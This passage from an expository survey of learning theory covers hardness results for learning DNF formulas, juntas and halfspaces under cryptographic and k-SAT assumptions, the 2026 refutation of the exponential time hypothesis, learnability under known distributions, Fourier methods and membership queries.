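Their proof depends on an unusual distribution. With a 2,048-bit N, the expanded input has about four million bits, and the first 2,048 determine all the others, so nearly every string of this length has probability zero. The result rules out an efficient distribution-free learner for formulas, but it doesn't show that formulas are hard to learn from uniformly random bits. It also applies only to learners that receive random examples, since the eavesdropper cannot decrypt messages of her choice. Dana Angluin and Kharitonov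 later extended several of the results to learners with membership queries.

### Simpler decryption functions

Other encryption systems have simpler decryption functions, and each can be used to show that a smaller class is hard to learn. Oded Regev designed systems based on lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and finding a short nonzero vector in one appears to be hard in high dimensions.

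Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed in 2009 that decryption in Regev's systems is an intersection of polynomially many polynomial threshold functions of degree 2. Roughly speaking, decryption checks whether a weighted sum z of the input bits avoids a set of intervals. z lies outside the interval from a to b when (z − a)(z − b) is positive, so each interval needs only one polynomial of degree 2. Feature expansion then turns the polynomials into halfspaces. Adding irrelevant variables increases n without changing the number of halfspaces, so intersections of nᶜ halfspaces are hard to learn for every constant c > 0 if a certain short-vector problem is hard to approximate.

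In 2010, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson proposed encryption systems in which each decryption function depends on only O(log n) bits of the encrypted message. This makes juntas of that size hard to learn. It also makes polynomial-size decision trees and DNF formulas hard to learn, since a junta on log₂ n variables can be written as a DNF formula with at most n terms. But Vardi notes that the proof combines two assumptions the three had introduced themselves, so researchers often still considered the question open under more common assumptions.

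Vardi's own proof instead uses learning with errors, a standard problem in lattice cryptography. The secret is a list of numbers modulo q. Each sample gives random coefficients and the sum of the secret numbers weighted by those coefficients, with a small random error added. Gaussian elimination would find the secret if there were no errors, just as it finds a parity, but cryptographers usually assume that with the errors no efficient algorithm can even distinguish the sums from random numbers. Vardi showed that, under subexponential versions of this assumption, it is hard to learn even juntas on somewhat fewer than log n variables, or decision trees whose size grows more slowly than any power of n.

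For DNF formulas with n terms, this gives a lower bound close to n^(log n). The fastest known algorithm takes much longer, 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) time, so how hard DNF formulas are to learn remains open even under this strong assumption.

### From random constraints to DNF formulas

A third group of results starts from k-SAT instead of encryption. k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an OR of k literals. A random list with many clauses almost certainly has no satisfying assignment. For example, with 100 variables and 1,000 random clauses of three literals, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰ · (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

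An algorithm refutes random k-SAT if it labels most random lists of clauses unsatisfiable but never does so for a satisfiable one. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can do this for 3-SAT when the number of clauses is a large constant times the number of variables. Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used a related assumption in 2016 to show that DNF formulas are hard to learn.

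1. Divide the given list of clauses into batches of t clauses each, and label these batches "no". Make an equal number of new batches from freshly drawn random clauses, and label them "yes".
2. Write each batch as a string of bits, with one bit for every combination of a clause in the batch and a literal. The bit is 1 if that clause contains that literal.
3. Run the DNF learner on batches chosen at random, and measure the error of its hypothesis on batches it hasn't seen.

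Suppose some assignment satisfies the whole list. It fails a clause exactly when the clause contains none of the literals that the assignment makes true, which is an AND of negated bits. The rule "the assignment fails at least one clause in the batch" is therefore a DNF formula with t terms. It correctly outputs no on every batch from the list and outputs yes on almost every new batch, because t random clauses are unlikely all to be satisfied. With three literals per clause and t = 100, the chance that all are satisfied is about one in 600,000. The learner can therefore find a hypothesis with low error.

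If the given list is random, both kinds of batches have the same distribution. The labels are then random, and no hypothesis can predict the unseen ones better than chance. We can therefore use the learner's error to tell whether the list is random or satisfiable, so an efficient DNF learner would give an efficient way to refute random k-SAT.

The number of terms, t, must grow faster than log n. Otherwise a long collection of new batches could include some that the assignment satisfies by accident, and the DNF formula would mislabel them. The assumption must cover long lists because a polynomial-time learner might need n² or n¹⁰ examples. Random lists become easier to refute as the number of clauses grows, but harder as each clause gets longer. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz therefore assumed that for every exponent c, there is a clause length k at which random lists of nᶜ clauses are hard to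 refute.

In 2021, Daniely and Gal Vardi extended the hardness result to DNF formulas with any number of terms that tends to infinity with n, however slowly. They assume the existence of local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a much longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Feature expansion learns k-term DNF formulas in polynomial time for every fixed k, but under this assumption no efficient algorithm can learn them once k grows with n. Under the same assumption, intersections of halfspaces are also hard to learn when the number of halfspaces grows with n.

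Daniely, Nati Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had reached nearly the same conclusions in 2014, in the first paper in this line, but from a stronger assumption. Their assumption covered many kinds of constraint besides ORs and much longer lists. Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer soon showed that it was false by finding an efficient refutation algorithm for these problems. The 2014 proofs were still valid, but they no longer gave any reason to believe that learning is hard. The later papers used the same general method with a different assumption.

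### Which assumptions have survived

The table sorts the main results by assumption. The last two rows contain assumptions that are now known to be false.

| Assumption | Hard to learn if it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RP ≠ NP | DNF formulas, for proper learners | open |
| One-way functions exist | Polynomial-size circuits, even with queries and uniform inputs | open |
| Cube roots modulo N are hard to compute | Polynomial-size Boolean formulas | open for ordinary computers, false for quantum computers |
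| Certain lattice problems are hard | Intersections of nᶜ halfspaces, small juntas, decision trees | open |
| Random k-SAT is hard to refute | DNF formulas with more than about log n terms | open |
| Local pseudorandom generators exist | DNF formulas with any growing number of terms | open |
| The 2014 assumption on random constraints | DNF formulas with any growing number of terms | refuted in 2015 |
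| The randomized exponential time hypothesis | Decision trees, DNF formulas and juntas, for learners that output DNF formulas | refuted in 2026 |

Peter Shor discovered in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, so the results based on factoring or RSA don't apply to learners that run on quantum computers. Researchers commonly assume that lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. In November 2025, Servedio judged that the assumptions now used in the work on random constraints had withstood considerable scrutiny. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) proves a hardness theorem that holds under either of two assumptions, one about lattices and the other about local pseudorandom generators.

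### The exponential time hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT instance with n variables in 2^(cn) time. This is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which would be true even if 3-SAT took only n^(log n) time.

The disproof that OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026, came from one of its models, and a paper from Anthropic dated the same day contains another. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

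2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than any constant multiple of n. For any fixed k, the algorithms also count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

OpenAI's paper contains two methods. One of them adds a parameter T that gradually disconnects the clauses from one another. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate it with the formula

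(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃).

Each clause scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the two scores and adding up the products over all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is 5. We can't just count the assignments for each clause separately, because the clauses share x₂. If we replace x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, and write the scores as polynomials so that they still have a value when T is between 0 and 1, the total becomes 5 − 2T.

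At T = 1, the second clause contains only x₃. The problem then splits into two parts, one with three solutions and the other with one, so the total is 3 · 1 = 3. The slope of the line is −2, and following it back to T = 0 gives the original count of 5. In larger problems the total is a polynomial of higher degree. The algorithm computes its value and derivatives at several settings of T where the problem nearly splits, and uses them to work out the value at T = 0. This method is already fast enough to disprove the ETH. OpenAI's best bound comes from the other method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

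The algorithms have no practical use at present. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's faster method is just exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. But a lower bound that assumes the ETH describes how running time grows as n tends to infinity, so it loses its support no matter how large n must be before the method becomes faster.

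### What the refutation changes for learning

Servedio cites a 2023 result that assumed the randomized exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under that assumption, no algorithm that outputs a DNF formula can learn DNF formulas with s terms, decision trees with s leaves, or juntas on log s variables in n^(Õ(log log s)) time. A related result about properly learning decision trees with membership queries also assumed that satisfiability problems take exponential time. Neither result is now evidence of hardness.

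The new 3-SAT algorithms don't provide a faster learner for any of these classes. The proofs showed how to turn a fast learner into a fast 3-SAT algorithm, and the new algorithms would help only with a conversion in the opposite direction. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such a conversion for a graph problem whose lower bound had also depended on the ETH. The problem is to turn a graph into separate, fully connected groups by adding or deleting at most k edges. Without the lower bound, a faster algorithm was possible, but finding one required a new way to encode the problem in short 3-SAT formulas.

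The obvious encoding gives no speedup for decision trees. A formula expressing that some tree with n leaves fits a sample needs about n log n variables just to describe the tree. On a formula of this size, the bound for the new algorithms has an exponent of about n√(log n) · log log n, which is worse than the O(n) exponent already known for finding a tree no larger than the target.

Brunner and colleagues suggest replacing the ETH with an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They proved it equivalent to the statement that 3-SAT with n variables cannot be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict the hypothesis. Many lower bounds outside learning theory still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

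The 2023 bound for learning probably can't be saved in this way. Suppose its proof turned a 3-SAT problem with v variables into a learning problem with n = 2^(√v) variables. Then log n would be √v, and the ETH's lower bound of 2^(cv) would become n^(c log n), much higher than n^(log log n). The same reasoning applies with any power of v below 1 in place of √v. The proof must therefore produce learning problems so large that writing them down takes longer than the running times the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out for 3-SAT.

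Other assumptions still imply many of the same hardness results. Proper learning of DNF formulas is still hard unless RP = NP, and under Vardi's assumption, decision trees and juntas are hard to learn even if the learner may output any hypothesis. Vardi's assumption is subexponential, like the ETH, but the new 3-SAT algorithms do not obviously undermine it. The straightforward way to write n equations in n unknowns as a 3-SAT formula uses at least about n² variables, and at that size the new algorithms' proven running time is far more than 2ⁿ.

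## What becomes learnable when the distribution is known?

A distribution-specific learner has to succeed for every target in the class, but only under one distribution D, which its designer knows in advance. Servedio notes that assuming a known distribution arguably goes against the spirit of Valiant's model, in which D stood for an unknown and arbitrarily complex environment. But knowing D makes many more classes learnable, whether the limit is on the number of examples or on running time.

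### Covering a class of concepts

Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let C contain every concept that labels only finitely many of them positive, plus the concept that labels them all positive. C shatters every finite set of inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite and no learner can succeed under every distribution. Under the uniform distribution, however, a random number has probability zero of belonging to any given finite set. The rule "always no" therefore has zero error for every finite target, and "always yes" has zero error for the all-positive target. One example is enough to choose between the two rules.

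*On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (Kulkarni, 1989) uses this class to show that a consistent hypothesis can be useless even when the class is easy to learn. If the target labels everything positive, a learner can output the finite set of numbers it has seen. This hypothesis fits every example but has error 1.

Whether a class C is learnable under a known D depends on how many substantially different concepts it contains. The distance between two concepts is the probability, under D, that they disagree. An ε-cover is a set of hypotheses such that every concept in C is within distance ε of at least one of them, and N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover. Benedek and Itai (1991), in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions*, proved that C is learnable under D if and only if N(ε) is finite for every ε > 0. For the class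 of finite sets and the whole interval, N(ε) is 2 for every ε below 1.

The learner builds an ε/2-cover and outputs the member that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. In Kulkarni's statement of the theorem,

m = (32/ε) ln(N(ε/2)/δ)

examples are enough. The proof is similar to the one for finite classes. Some member of the cover has error at most ε/2, so it should make at most half as many mistakes as any member with error above ε. The union bound over the N(ε/2) members then limits the chance that a bad one wins. The learner uses its knowledge of D only to build the cover.

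At least log₂((1 − δ)N(2ε)) examples are necessary, for the following reason.

1. Choose concepts that are all more than 2ε apart, until there is no room for another. Every concept is then within 2ε of a chosen one, so there are at least N(2ε) of them.
2. No hypothesis can be within ε of two chosen concepts.
3. Once the m inputs are fixed, there are only 2^m possible lists of labels. The learner therefore has at most 2^m possible outputs, and it succeeds for at most 2^m of the chosen concepts.

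These bounds determine whether a class is learnable, but they can be far apart. For thresholds under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 1,700 examples and the lower bound is 2. The upper bound uses the ten thresholds 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, which form an ε/2-cover. A direct calculation shows that 36 examples are enough for any threshold consistent with them.

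Some classes are unlearnable even under the uniform distribution. For example, let the k-th concept label a number in [0, 1] positive if the k-th digit of its binary expansion is 1. Any two of these concepts disagree on half of the interval. If ε is below 1/4, no hypothesis is within distance ε of more than one of them, so no finite cover exists. However many examples the learner has, infinitely many digits will match all the labels by chance.

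A class of VC dimension d has a cover of size (1/ε)^(O(d)) under every distribution. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) concludes that, apart from a logarithmic factor, Benedek and Itai's bound is never worse than Hanneke's distribution-free bound. It can be much better, but not for every distribution. The proof that (d − 1)/(16ε) examples are necessary fixes the distribution and randomizes only the labels, so this lower bound also holds for a learner that knows the distribution.

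### One learner for a family of distributions

Benedek and Itai's method gives a separate learner for each distribution. They conjectured that a single learner can work for every distribution D in a known family whenever one bound on N(ε) holds for the whole family. Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability* (1994). Hopkins, Kane and colleagues give a similar counterexample in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023).

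Each input is an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. The concept fᵢ answers yes when xᵢ = 0. Under the distribution Dᵢ, the symbol xᵢ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every other symbol xⱼ is independently 0 with probability pⱼ, 1 with probability pⱼ, and otherwise 2, where

pⱼ = 1/log₂(j + 255).

These probabilities start at 1/8 and fall towards zero very slowly.

Under any Dᵢ, all but a limited number of the concepts are close to "always no" and therefore close to one another. The size of the cover depends on ε but not on i, as the conjecture requires. Suppose the target is fᵢ, the distribution is Dᵢ, and the learner does not know i. In the sample, xᵢ is 0 in every positive example and 1 in every negative one. Any other symbol xⱼ follows the same pattern by chance with probability pⱼ^m. Because pⱼ falls so slowly, the sum of these probabilities over all j is infinite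 for every m, and infinitely many positions fit the pattern. The learner therefore can't tell which Dᵢ's small cover to use, and if it picks the wrong position, its error is one half.

Nobody has found a general condition for learnability under a family of distributions. Hopkins and colleagues proved that a learner must be able to estimate the distances between most pairs of concepts from unlabeled inputs. This ability is not sufficient, because in their counterexample learning fails even though a few inputs determine most of the distances exactly. It is sufficient if the cover sizes are bounded and the learner also knows which of its estimates are accurate.

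### Competing with a learner that knows D

In 2011, Malte Darnstädt and Hans Simon asked whether a single learner could do nearly as well under every D as the best learner designed for that D. They called such a learner "smart." Two years later, they and Balázs Szörényi showed that smart learners do not exist in general. They found a concept class and a family of distributions for which learners that know the distribution reach low error quickly, while any learner that doesn't know it does hardly better than guessing under some distribution in the family, no matter how many examples it has.

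Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, attribute this failure to guarantees that nobody could check from unlabeled data. Suppose there are a million inputs, and every concept gives the same label to all but at most 1,000 of them. Under the uniform distribution, a learner can look at one label and predict it everywhere, with an average error of at most about 0.2 percent. But if D puts most of its probability on the exceptions and a few other inputs, this learner may often be wrong. To rule that out, we would have to check that D looks uniform, which takes on the order of 1,000 unlabeled inputs because repeats only start to appear at about that sample size when D is uniform.

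Dughmi and Pour formalize this check as a certifier, which estimates a learner's error from an unlabeled sample. Its average estimate must be at least as high as the learner's true error under every distribution, including those the learner was not designed for. They then judge a single learner only against error rates that a certifier can establish. The one-inclusion graph algorithm meets this standard for every class. If a learner that knows D has a certified error of a with m examples, this algorithm achieves a constant multiple of a, plus an arbitrarily small extra term, with about m² examples. In general, no learner can achieve this with substantially fewer than m² examples.

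A sequel, *Relatively Smart II* (2026), proves the same guarantee for any learner that outputs a concept in C consistent with the sample. The guarantee holds even in Kulkarni's example, where a consistent learner can have error 1 although a learner that knows D has error 0, because no certifier can establish the zero error. If D were uniform on a huge finite set of numbers instead of the whole interval, a small sample would almost certainly look the same. The class shatters that set, so any learner would have an error of about one half on some target. A certifier therefore has to report an error of about one half in both cases.

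The extra data can also be unlabeled. Dughmi and Pour describe a learner that uses m labeled examples and about m² unlabeled inputs. It pools all the inputs and applies the best learning strategy for the uniform distribution on the pool. Finding this strategy can take a very long time. Suppose an algorithm can access C only through a subroutine that finds the concept that makes the fewest mistakes on a given list of examples. If it calls the subroutine only polynomially many times, it cannot in general avoid the nearly quadratic increase in labels, even when it knows D exactly.

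### Running time under the uniform distribution

Most research on running time under a known distribution assumes the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings, so each bit is an independent fair coin flip. The table compares the fastest known algorithms that use only random examples. A read-once formula contains each variable at most once, and a monotone function never changes from yes to no when an input bit changes from 0 to 1.

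| Class | Every distribution | Uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas with polynomially many terms | 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) | n^(O(log(n/ε))) |
| Read-once DNF formulas | 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) | polynomial |
| Polynomial-size circuits of constant depth r ≥ 3 | 2^(O(n)) | n^(O((log(n/ε))^r)) |
| k-juntas | about n^k | about n^(0.6k) |
| Monotone functions | 2^(O(n)) | n^(O(√n/ε)) |

The speedup for DNF formulas comes from ignoring long terms. A term with 14 literals is true on a uniform input with probability 2⁻¹⁴, or about one in 16,000. If we drop every term with 14 or more literals from a DNF formula with 100 terms, its output changes on at most 100 · 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.6 percent, of the inputs. This doesn't work for every distribution, because under some distributions a term with hundreds of literals is true half the time.

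In 1990, Karsten Verbeurgt used this observation to show that DNF formulas with polynomially many terms can be learned in n^(O(log(n/ε))) time. In the argument below, the target has s terms and the sample has m examples.

1. Choose a length t and imagine dropping every term of the target with more than t literals. The shortened formula differs from the target with probability at most s · 2^(−t). If t is somewhat larger than log₂(ms/δ), the sample probably contains no input on which the two differ. The shortened formula then fits all the labels.
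2. List every possible term with at most t literals, and delete those that are true in any negative example. All the terms of the shortened formula remain on the list.
3. Repeatedly choose the term that is true in the largest number of positive examples not yet covered. The s or fewer terms of the shortened formula cover all the positive examples, so the best choice always covers at least a fraction 1/s of those that remain. After about s ln m choices, no positive examples are left.

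The OR of the chosen terms is consistent with the sample. It has about s ln m terms, each with at most t literals, so by the counting bound a polynomial number of examples is enough. Because the sample size is polynomial, t is proportional to log(n/ε), and the list in step 2 has n^(O(t)) terms.

Read-once DNF formulas show more directly how much depends on the distribution. In 1987, Kearns, Ming Li, Leonard Pitt and Valiant found a polynomial-time learner for them under the uniform distribution. They also proved that learning them in polynomial time under every distribution would be just as hard as learning all DNF formulas. To turn an ordinary DNF formula into a read-once formula, we can give every term its own copy of each variable. The formula

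(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃)

becomes

(y₁ ∧ y₂) ∨ (z₁ ∧ z₃).

In the new examples, y₁ and z₁ are always equal because both are copies of x₁, so a learner designed for uniform inputs may fail on them.

### Fourier coefficients

Another way to use the uniform distribution is to write each concept as a polynomial and estimate its coefficients from the data. It is convenient to write −1 for yes or true, and 1 for no or false. The AND of two variables is then

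f(x₁, x₂) = 1/2 + (1/2)x₁ + (1/2)x₂ − (1/2)x₁x₂.

When both variables are true, for example, this gives 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1. When only x₁ is true, it gives 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

Every function f of n bits can be written in exactly one way as a sum with one term for each set S of variables. Each term is a number c_S times the product of the variables in S. This product is the parity of those variables, since it equals −1 exactly when an odd number of them are true. The numbers c_S are the Fourier coefficients of f, and the degree of a coefficient is the number of variables in S.

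Each coefficient is also an average over uniform inputs:

c_S = average of f(x) · (product of the variables in S).

To find the coefficient of x₁ in the example, we multiply f by x₁ on each of the four inputs, which gives 1, 1, −1 and 1, and average the results to get 1/2. The formula works because any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their product averages to zero. Multiplying f by one parity and averaging therefore cancels every other term in the expression, although the terms don't cancel under most other distributions.

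For the same reason, the squared coefficients of any yes/no function add up to 1. In the example, the four squares are each 1/4. We can therefore think of the function as having a total weight of 1, divided among its coefficients.

### The low-degree algorithm

In 1989, Nati Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan introduced a three-step algorithm that learns any function with little weight above some degree d.

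1. For every set S of at most d variables, estimate c_S by averaging the label times the product of the variables in S over the sample.
2. Add up the corresponding terms to get a polynomial g of degree d.
3. Output the sign of g as the hypothesis.

Whenever the sign of g is wrong, g differs from f by at least 1. The error is therefore at most the average of (f − g)². This average equals the weight of f above degree d, which g leaves out, plus the sum of the squared errors of the estimates.

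With 20 variables and d = 2, there are 211 coefficients to estimate. With m examples, the squared error of each estimate averages at most 1/m, so 4,220 examples keep the average total to at most 0.05. If the target has at most 0.05 of its weight above degree 2, the average error of the hypothesis is at most 0.1. In general, the running time for n variables is n^(O(d)).

The algorithm can estimate every coefficient from the same sample, and it does not search for a consistent hypothesis. It also needs a much weaker approximation than the polynomial threshold method for learning under every distribution. That method requires a polynomial with the right sign on every input, but this algorithm's polynomial can be badly wrong on some inputs if it is close to f on average. Low-degree polynomials are also useful when no concept matches the labels, provided that the learner fits them by regression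 instead of estimating each coefficient.

Linial, Mansour and Nisan applied the algorithm to constant-depth circuits, which can have several layers of AND and OR gates, with any number of inputs to each gate. Their proof uses Johan Håstad's switching lemma. If we fix most of the variables to random values, an OR of short ANDs very likely becomes simple enough for a shallow decision tree to compute. We can rewrite that tree as an AND of short ORs, which merges with the layer of AND gates above it. Repeating this removes one layer at a time, until a shallow tree computes the whole circuit.

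A decision tree that asks at most t questions on any path has no coefficients above degree t. If the original circuit had much weight at very high degrees, some high-degree products would probably still contain more than t unfixed variables after the random fixing, giving the tree weight above degree t. So nearly all of the circuit's weight must be at low degrees. For circuits of polynomial size and depth r, degree (log(n/ε))^r is enough up to a constant factor, which gives the running time in the table. Kharitonov's result on factoring makes a polynomial-time algorithm for all constant depths unlikely.

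Researchers have since found similar bounds for other classes. For example, any function of k halfspaces has nearly all of its weight below a degree that depends on k and ε but not on n. For fixed k and ε, the low-degree algorithm therefore learns these functions in polynomial time. But the degree grows as ε shrinks, and at an error of 1/n the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search.

### Juntas and parities

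The low-degree algorithm fails on parities. The parity of k variables is a single product, so it has one coefficient equal to 1, at degree k, and the rest are 0. If d is less than k, every estimate is close to zero and the hypothesis is no better than guessing. With d = k, the algorithm has to estimate about n^k coefficients.

Gaussian elimination learns parities quickly, but a k-junta can be any function of its k variables. The hard part is finding which variables matter. Once the learner has found them, it can easily fill in a table of the function's 2^k values. About 2^k log n examples contain enough information to identify the variables, but trying every set of k variables takes about n^k time.

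The first substantially faster algorithm combines Fourier coefficients with Gaussian elimination. Choose some degree d below k, and consider two cases.

- **The junta has a nonzero coefficient of degree between 1 and d.** Every variable in the corresponding product matters. A nonzero coefficient of a k-junta is at least 2^(1−k) in size, so the learner can detect it by checking all products of up to d variables, which takes about n^d time.
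- **All of those coefficients are zero.** A theorem from cryptography then shows that the junta is a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most k − d. The learner can find it by feature expansion and Gaussian elimination. This takes about n^(2.37(k−d)) time, where 2.37 is the exponent of the fastest known matrix multiplication.

A parity is an extreme example of the second case, since it has degree 1 modulo 2. The two running times are equal when d is about 0.7k, so *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) gives the algorithm's running time as about n^(0.7k).

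Gregory Valiant lowered the exponent to 0.6k by speeding up the search for coefficients. His method is based on the light bulb problem, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s. Among many light bulbs that flicker at random, two are on at the same time more often than by chance, and the task is to find them without comparing every pair. To find a coefficient of degree d, we can split its variables into two halves. The product of one half, multiplied by the label, matches the product of the other half unusually often. There are about n^(d/2) products and therefore about n^d pairs, but fast matrix multiplication finds the correlated pair in about n^(0.8d) time.

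If we replace n^d with n^(0.8d) in the first case, the two running times are equal when d is about 0.75k, at about n^(0.6k). With 1,000 variables and k = 10, this reduces 10³⁰ steps to about 10¹⁸, ignoring other factors. The modulo-2 method needs correct labels, so only the search for coefficients is available when labels are randomly flipped. The best running time that *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) gives for this case is about n^(0.8k).

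Servedio still listed n^(0.6k) as the fastest known running time in November 2025. According to *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (2023), the existing approaches to the light bulb problem seem to have reached their limits. There is also little evidence that a much faster algorithm is impossible. Vardi uses lattice assumptions to show that juntas are hard to learn under arbitrary distributions, but leaves open whether similar results hold for uniformly distributed examples.

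Juntas are also the main obstacle to learning DNF formulas in polynomial time under the uniform distribution. A polynomial-time DNF learner would learn every junta on log₂ n variables. Conversely, dropping the long terms turns a DNF formula with s terms into a junta on about s log₂(s/ε) variables. Learning DNF formulas and learning juntas are therefore essentially the same problem when the number of terms grows very slowly with n. Both become much easier if the learner can choose its own inputs.

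### Monotone functions and the failure of boosting

Monotone functions do not have this problem with hidden variables. Let Iᵢ be the probability that flipping bit i of a uniform input changes the function's answer. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 can only change a monotone function's answer from no to yes, so these changes all contribute to the coefficient of xᵢ with the same sign, and the coefficient equals Iᵢ. In a parity, the changes go equally often in both directions and cancel.

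If a monotone function depends on only k variables, each of those variables has a coefficient of at least 2^(1−k). A learner can therefore find all the relevant variables by estimating n coefficients, which takes time polynomial in n and 2^k.

When a monotone function depends on many variables, the individual coefficients may be tiny, but one of them is still large enough for weak learning. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every product that contains xᵢ. It follows that Iᵢ is equal to the sum of c_S² over all sets S that contain i. If we add this up over all n variables, the square of a coefficient of degree j appears j times. Every square except that of the constant term c₀ therefore appears at least once, which gives

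I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ ≥ 1 − c₀².

If c₀ is between −1/2 and 1/2, the right side is at least 3/4, so some Iᵢ is at least 3/(4n), and the rule "answer xᵢ" has error at most 1/2 − 3/(8n). If c₀ is outside that range, "always yes" or "always no" has error at most 1/4. A learner that tries these n + 2 rules on a sample and chooses the best one is therefore a polynomial-time weak learner. In 1994, Kearns, Li and Valiant obtained a guarantee of this kind, with error 1/2 − Ω(1/n).

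Under the uniform distribution, boosting cannot turn this weak learner into a polynomial-time learner for every error ε, because no such learner exists. The proof needs no unproven assumption. For n = 100, consider functions that output 1 when more than 50 bits are 1 and 0 when fewer than 50 are. On inputs with exactly 50 ones, the outputs can be anything and the function will still be monotone, because changing 0s to 1s never turns one such input into another. There are about 10²⁹ of these inputs, with a total probability of 0.08.

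We label each middle input with a fair coin flip. A learner can't predict the labels it hasn't seen, so if it sees only a tiny fraction of them, its average error is at least about 0.04. To reach an error of 0.01, it must see about three quarters of the 10²⁹ inputs. For larger n, the middle inputs together have probability about 0.8/√n, while their number grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. An error much smaller than 1/√n therefore requires exponentially many examples, but an efficient learner's running time must be polynomial in 1/ε.

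The argument for strong learning breaks down when Schapire's boosting method changes the distribution. Suppose the first hypothesis outputs yes when more than half of the bits are 1. It is wrong on only about half of the middle inputs, or about 4 percent of all inputs when n = 100. The next distribution gives these mistakes a total probability of one half, so the weak learner's guarantee no longer applies. No other efficient weak learner could work for every distribution that boosting might create, because monotone functions shatter the set of middle inputs. If D is uniform on that set, achieving even an error of 1/2 − 1/n requires exponentially many examples.

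In 1998, Avrim Blum, Carl Burch and John Langford proved a stronger limit, that even under the uniform distribution no polynomial-time learner for monotone functions can guarantee an error below 1/2 − O(log n/√n). When n is large, such a learner therefore cannot guarantee an error of 0.4. Ryan O'Donnell and Karl Wimmer later found an algorithm that matches the 1998 limit.

Nader Bshouty and Christino Tamon used the low-degree algorithm to learn monotone functions to any error ε in n^(O(√n/ε)) time. Each Iᵢ is a Fourier coefficient, so the squares of the Iᵢ add up to at most 1, and the Iᵢ themselves add up to at most √n. The sum of the Iᵢ also equals the total, over all degrees, of the degree times the Fourier weight at that degree. The weight above degree d is therefore at most √n/d, and a degree of about √n/ε is enough. With a million variables and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000. Servedio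 reports that Eric Blais and several co-authors have proved a nearly matching lower bound.

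## What does a learner gain by choosing its own examples?

Membership queries let a learner pick any input x and request f(x), so it can change one variable at a time and see whether the output changes. Without them, the learner has to work out which variables matter from inputs it did not choose, so the fastest known way to learn a k-junta takes about n^(0.6k) time, even when the inputs are uniformly random. In PAC learning with membership queries, the learner still draws random examples from D as well, and its hypothesis must still have error at most ε under every D.

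### Finding the variables of a junta

Servedio gives the example of a 3-junta on 1,000 variables:

(x₁ ∧ ¬x₃₇₅) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₈₈₈).

A learner without queries may have to try most of the roughly 166 million sets of three variables. A learner with queries can start from any two inputs with different labels. Here the all-zeros input is labeled no, and the input with x₁ = 0 and 1s everywhere else is labeled yes. These inputs differ in 999 positions, at least one of which must affect the label.

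The learner changes half of the 999 positions from 0 to 1 and queries the new input. This input always has a different label from one of the two original inputs, and differs from that one in only about 500 positions. The learner keeps this pair and repeats. With 1s in positions 2 to 501, the label is no, and it stays no when the 1s extend to position 751 and then to 876. When they extend to 938, the label is yes, so a relevant variable lies between 877 and 938. After ten queries, the learner has two inputs with different labels that differ only in x₈₈₈.

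To find the other variables, the learner fixes x₈₈₈ at 0 and then at 1, and tries random values for everything else. If two inputs with the same x₈₈₈ have different labels, a binary search between them finds a new variable. A few dozen random inputs are enough to find such a pair, because a non-constant function of j variables takes each of its values on at least a fraction 2^(−j) of inputs. For k = 3, the learner can find all the variables and the function's eight values with about 180 queries and a failure probability of about 1 in 300. In general, the method takes time polynomial in n and 2^k. It finds the target exactly, so the distribution D does not matter.

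### Replacing equivalence queries with random examples

Most query algorithms for arbitrary distributions come from exact learning with membership and equivalence queries, a model with no distribution. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compared several kinds of query, including the equivalence query. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a hypothesis h and either learns that h equals f on every input or receives a counterexample, an input on which h is wrong. In exact learning, the learner must find f itself, whichever counterexamples it receives.

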